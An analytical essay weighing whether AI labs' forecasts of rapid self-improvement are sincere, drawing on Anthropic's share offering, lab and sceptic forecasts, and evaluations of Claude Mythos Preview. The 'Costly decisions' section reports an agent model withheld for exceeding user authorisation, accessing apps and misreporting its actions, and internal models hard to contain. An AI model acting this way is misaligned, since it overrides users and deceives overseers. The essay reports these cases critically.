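If Giansiracusa is right that a coordinated slowdown is impossible, Anthropic could propose one without ever having to slow down, and still get credit for being responsible. The proposal would then be poor evidence of the company's sincerity. But his argument is not evidence against the forecast behind the proposal, because a company that wants to win the AI race can still be right about where it leads.

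The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because Anthropic often makes dramatic announcements. In April it withheld a model as too dangerous, and in May Clark published his forecast of automated AI research. If such announcements came at random about once a month, there would be a 37% chance of at least one within a week of any given date.

### How the share offering went

The offering was larger than planned. Anthropic (2026) had proposed to sell 825 million shares, some of them on behalf of existing shareholders, at $70 to $78 each. Investors bought 980 million at $83, and the banks managing the sale took up their option on another 147 million. Anthropic reported gross proceeds of $93.5 billion, of which it received $91.6 billion. It also sold $26 billion of shares privately to seven technology companies. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026)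 described the offering as the largest in history.

Anthropic's share price has been too unstable to be a good guide to whether self-improvement is near. The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed that day at just over $97, 17% above the offer price (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). Within a week they had closed below $83. They then rose for six trading days in a row and reached $121.04 on 3 December (MarketWatch, *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100*, 2026). Investors are still working out how to value a company with such a short public record, according to The Queenslander's *Anthropic nabs Nasdaq 100 spot after wild post-IPO ride* (2026).

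Published valuations of the company are also hard to compare. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) gives about $1.5 trillion at the offer price, while MarketWatch gives $1.58 trillion at a share price 46% higher. The first figure is fully diluted, meaning it includes shares the company has promised but not yet issued, and the second evidently counts far fewer.

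If the offering price had been 10% lower, Anthropic would have received about $9 billion less, so a lot of money depends on investors' expectations. But the offering doesn't show that talk of self-improvement sold the shares. Anthropic reported third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion, more than 12 times as much as a year earlier, which would attract investors even without an intelligence explosion. The private purchases are weak evidence of what well-informed outsiders believe, because the buyers included Nvidia, Google and Microsoft, which make or rent out computing hardware and gain when an AI company spends more on it.

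Anthropic's statements to investors ranged from vague to specific. On its website for the offering, it called AI "one of the most consequential technologies in human history", and Amodei spoke in a promotional video of "an age of miracles". Both statements are vague enough to be hard to disprove. In its filing, the company warned more specifically that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated AI progress. Investors can sue over misleading statements in such a filing, so the warning deserves more weight than a blog post. But companies also list remote risks in these documents to protect themselves, so Anthropic's executives may not have considered the event likely.

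### What a motive does to the evidence

How much a motive matters depends on what the company would have said if its claim were false. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that RSI is near, and then a lab announces that it is. The lab would make this announcement 90% of the time if it were true. The listener's new estimate depends on how often the lab would make it if it were false:

| Chance of the announcement if RSI is not near | Listener's estimate afterwards |
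|---|---|
| 10% | 69% |
| 60% | 27% |
| 90% | 20% |

In the last row, the lab would make the same claim whether or not it was true, so the listener learns nothing from it. A commercial motive can make a lab's claim worthless as evidence, but it cannot make the claim less likely to be true than it was before the lab spoke. Critics are therefore mistaken when they conclude that a claim is false because the lab had a motive to make it.

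Measurements depend less on a company's honesty. Anyone can run a public model on a benchmark, and a proof checker's result doesn't depend on who has a financial stake in it. METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before depends partly on Anthropic's honesty, because METR was independent but relied on data that Anthropic supplied and partly redacted.

A motive can still affect which measurements a company publishes and how prominently. In its June essay, Anthropic put the less flattering of its two tests of Claude's research judgement in a footnote. But it published the result, and it volunteered that its count of code overstated the productivity gain. These choices fit selective emphasis better than deceit.

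Williams also rejects any comparison with Elizabeth Holmes, whose company Theranos sold blood tests that did not work. He notes that AI pioneers and people with impressive forecasting records take the possibility of imminent superintelligence seriously, and that not all of them work for the AI companies. He adds that the technology demonstrably works. The first point better answers the charge about motives. The second justifies the labs' present revenue, but labs with a working product can still exaggerate their forecasts.

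### Costly decisions

Actions that cost a company money are better evidence of what it believes than its announcements. On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model fell short on safety. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said it had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. According to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026), these evaluations tested whether a model stays within what users have authorised and how it reports its actions.

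OpenAI gave up something of value when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. Gangwar (2026) wrote in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that people had expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially in working without human help. But the loss was limited, because OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The company also had commercial reasons to hold GPT-6.1 Astra back, since an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is a bad product.

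The decision is good evidence that OpenAI's safety standards are more than advertising. It is little evidence about whether RSI is near, and it may slightly support the sceptics, because if a more capable agent is also less trustworthy, a lab has to check the agent's research more carefully and human review remains a bottleneck.

On 24 November Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, and that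 keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

When the report appeared, Anthropic's shares had been trading for less than a week, and they closed below the offer price the next day. Employees who owned shares had little to gain from such a story, which makes it hard to believe that the alarm is a sales technique. A cynic could reply that investors want to hear that the labs have models "far more powerful than their public ones". Still, the report makes it more likely that the people closest to the models are sincere. They could still be wrong, particularly since the labs tend to attract people who already expect rapid progress. A pause in training would be much stronger evidence that the companies believe their warnings.

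### Claude Mythos Preview as a test case

Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 is a useful test of the charge, because outsiders later checked its claims. Anthropic claimed "a leap" in the model's ability to find flaws in software and work out how to exploit them. It considered the model too dangerous for general release, so it gave selected organisations access under Project Glasswing, with up to $100 million in credits, to let them repair their software first. The funding round that valued Anthropic at $965 billion followed seven weeks later.

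The Mythos announcement immediately drew suspicion. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quoted a critic who thought the announcement "smells overhyped", because outsiders could not evaluate the model or tell what role humans had played. Marcus himself called the question of whether Mythos was AGI, or human-level general AI, a red herring, because AI can do harm without reaching that level. Critics also accused Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, of being too alarmist about the model. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Wiblin answered that he was "50/50" on whether people had overstated its abilities.

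The UK government's AI Security Institute was able to test the model. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the institute called Mythos a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. Quinn pointed out on the technology news site Digit that the institute could not determine whether Mythos could attack well-defended systems.

In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gathered the public evidence and examined finding software flaws separately from exploiting them. Finding a flaw might mean noticing a line of code that could corrupt a computer's memory. Exploiting it means working out an input that uses the flaw to crash the program or run the attacker's own code.

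Epoch AI combined about 15 security benchmarks into one index to measure exploitation. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval from 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Mythos was clearly better than GPT-5.5 on newer and harder tests. Epoch AI found that some sceptics who had called the two models equally good had relied on results from an early version of Mythos, or from tests so easy that both models scored near the maximum.

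The evidence on finding flaws was much less clear. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious recorded flaws was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing had also paid for a great deal of searching, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. The start-up AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had presented as examples.

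Epoch AI's best counterexample was curl, which is among the most heavily inspected software in the world. Its maintainers had reportedly checked it with several other AI tools. Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools. There may have been few flaws left to find, so the result doesn't show how Mythos compares with older models on less heavily inspected code.

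The organisations that used Mythos were more enthusiastic, but their comments aren't conclusive either. Mozilla rated Mythos as equal to elite security researchers, although the model found no new kinds of flaw. Palo Alto Networks reported that frontier models had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks, but those models included OpenAI's.

Epoch AI concluded that Mythos was a large improvement at exploiting flaws. Its advantage at finding flaws on a fixed budget probably lay mostly in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious. Anthropic's word "leap" was therefore justified for exploiting flaws but unproven for finding them. Anyone who dismissed the announcement as salesmanship would have missed a real and dangerous advance.

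It is less clear that the advance is evidence of self-improvement. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Mowshowitz argued that Mythos did not break the trend after accounting for its greater size and the time since earlier models. He thought the real change was the renewed ability to make models larger. If so, much of the jump came from computing power, which a lab can buy without using AI to do research.

### Forecasts by the labs

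In March 2025 Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within about a year. By September 2025 AI was clearly not writing 90% of code across the software industry. Even at Anthropic, AI's share of code had only just passed 80% in May 2026, by the company's conservative count.

Amodei's forecast was wrong, but people who thought it absurd may have been further off. Claude's share of Anthropic's code was in the low single digits at the beginning of 2025. Someone who predicted that it would reach 20% by mid-2026 would have missed by 60 percentage points, while Amodei's forecast of nearly 100% missed by less than 20.

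OpenAI's forecast did better. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced internal goals of an automated research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. He warned that the company might completely fail to meet them. OpenAI declared the first goal met on 6 September. It had set the goal, defined it and judged the result itself, which makes the success less impressive. Its agents still often needed human help on longer tasks, but most human interns do too, so the claim is fair on a loose definition of "intern". The 2028 goal will be a better test, because a researcher has to choose worthwhile questions without much supervision.

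### Forecasts by doubters

Sceptical forecasters have made some larger mistakes. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Williams cites this as evidence that people with extreme views about AI have often forecast its abilities better than their critics.

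A single surprise does not prove that a forecaster is bad. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about one in 43 of the events they give a 2.3% chance should happen. But the result does favour people who gave higher odds. Someone who had given the gold medal a 50% chance would have assigned about 22 times as much probability to what happened. Cotra's January forecast of time horizons for 2026 was also too low.

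Gary Marcus's best-known forecast is the title of his March 2022 essay in *Nautilus*, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. ChatGPT appeared eight months later. Models built on deep learning have since gone from struggling with school mathematics to earning gold-medal-level scores on International Mathematical Olympiad problems, so the title was badly wrong about progress. Some of the essay has lasted better, such as its complaint that the systems were unreliable and its call for symbolic tools, which labs have since added.

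The title also had no date or measure, so it is hard to score fairly. Anthropic's statement that RSI "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for" has the same problem. It would be true if RSI arrived in 2028 or 2045, and nobody could call it false if RSI never came.

Forecasts of how useful AI would be at work have sometimes been too optimistic, as the experts' predictions for METR's 2025 trial were. The labs' good record of forecasting capabilities may therefore not carry over to their forecasts about faster research, because a forecaster can be right about how models will do on tests and wrong about how much this will help.

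### The AI Futures Project changes its dates

Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, heads the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI development. In 2021 he wrote a scenario of how AI might develop up to 2026, which Williams says has held up surprisingly well. This counts in Kokotajlo's favour, though people remember the scenario partly because it did well. Other scenarios from 2021 that failed get much less attention.

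The project's best-known work, *AI 2027*, came out in April 2025. In that scenario, AI takes over the programming at a leading lab in 2027 and superintelligence follows within months. The authors' median estimates were somewhat later. In December 2025 they published a new model that put full automation of coding several years later than their previous model had, mainly because they now expected AI to speed up research less before then.

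On 10 November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* moved the forecasts sharply back towards earlier dates. All of its authors now thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development substantially. Previously, even the author with the earliest forecast had given such AI only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The update also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

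Critics can fairly say that a date that moves years later and then earlier again within twelve months is not a solid basis for policy. But good forecasters should change their forecasts when the evidence changes, and a group that only wanted attention would have had little reason to publish the longer estimate in December. The revisions mainly show that these dates depend heavily on one uncertain quantity, how much AI speeds up research. The forecasters lengthened their timelines when they expected less acceleration from partial automation, and shortened them mainly because of an estimate that AI was already speeding up one lab's research.

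The November forecast therefore does not independently support the view that progress has accelerated. If that estimate is too high, the forecast is probably too early. But it has the advantage that it can be checked soon. If 2027 ends without AI that can replace the best researchers, and nobody has slowed development, the forecast will clearly have been wrong.

### Speed and scale, or direction

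Williams, a philosopher, uses this record to ask what a reasonable sceptic can still deny. He describes what he calls the "superintelligence perspective" as three claims: that AI will automate most of the work of building better AI within a few years, that this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any human at almost every cognitive task, and that those systems will transform the world very soon afterwards. Each claim predicts the direction of change as well as its speed and scale.

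A responsible sceptic, in Williams's account, accepts what present systems can do and doesn't confidently predict that deep learning will soon stall, or assume that human abilities depend on something machines could never reproduce. It is still reasonable to start with a strong presumption against the largest and fastest transformation in history, because "crazy things rarely happen". But the Olympiad forecast shows the danger of relying on that presumption for too long instead of looking at how fast a particular technology is improving.

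Williams argues that the best sceptical arguments show at most that self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence more uneven and less powerful, and social change more gradual than proponents expect, not that AI is heading in a different direction. This fairly describes the arguments of Naam, Lambert, Narayanan and Kapoor, who all expect AI to become much more capable. It doesn't fit LeCun's and Marcus's older claims that language models are the wrong kind of system, because those claims are about AI's direction.

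But people who agree about the direction of change can still disagree greatly about its speed and scale. Feedback loops with an *r* of 0.9 and 1.1 both speed up progress, but it eventually settles to a steady pace at 0.9 and keeps accelerating at 1.1. A school system with 30 years to adapt to AI can retrain its teachers and rewrite its curriculum, but one with three years probably can't. The labs and their critics are mostly arguing about speed and scale, so a sceptic who is right about them is right about something important.

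Williams's practical conclusion is harder to resist. He knows of no decisive sceptical argument, so responsible sceptics have to allow that their opponents might be right, and he thinks this possibility should weigh heavily in collective decisions. Even someone who puts the chance of rapid self-improvement at one in ten has reason to want independent investigators inside the labs now, because the investigators would need time to learn what to measure before the answer became urgent.
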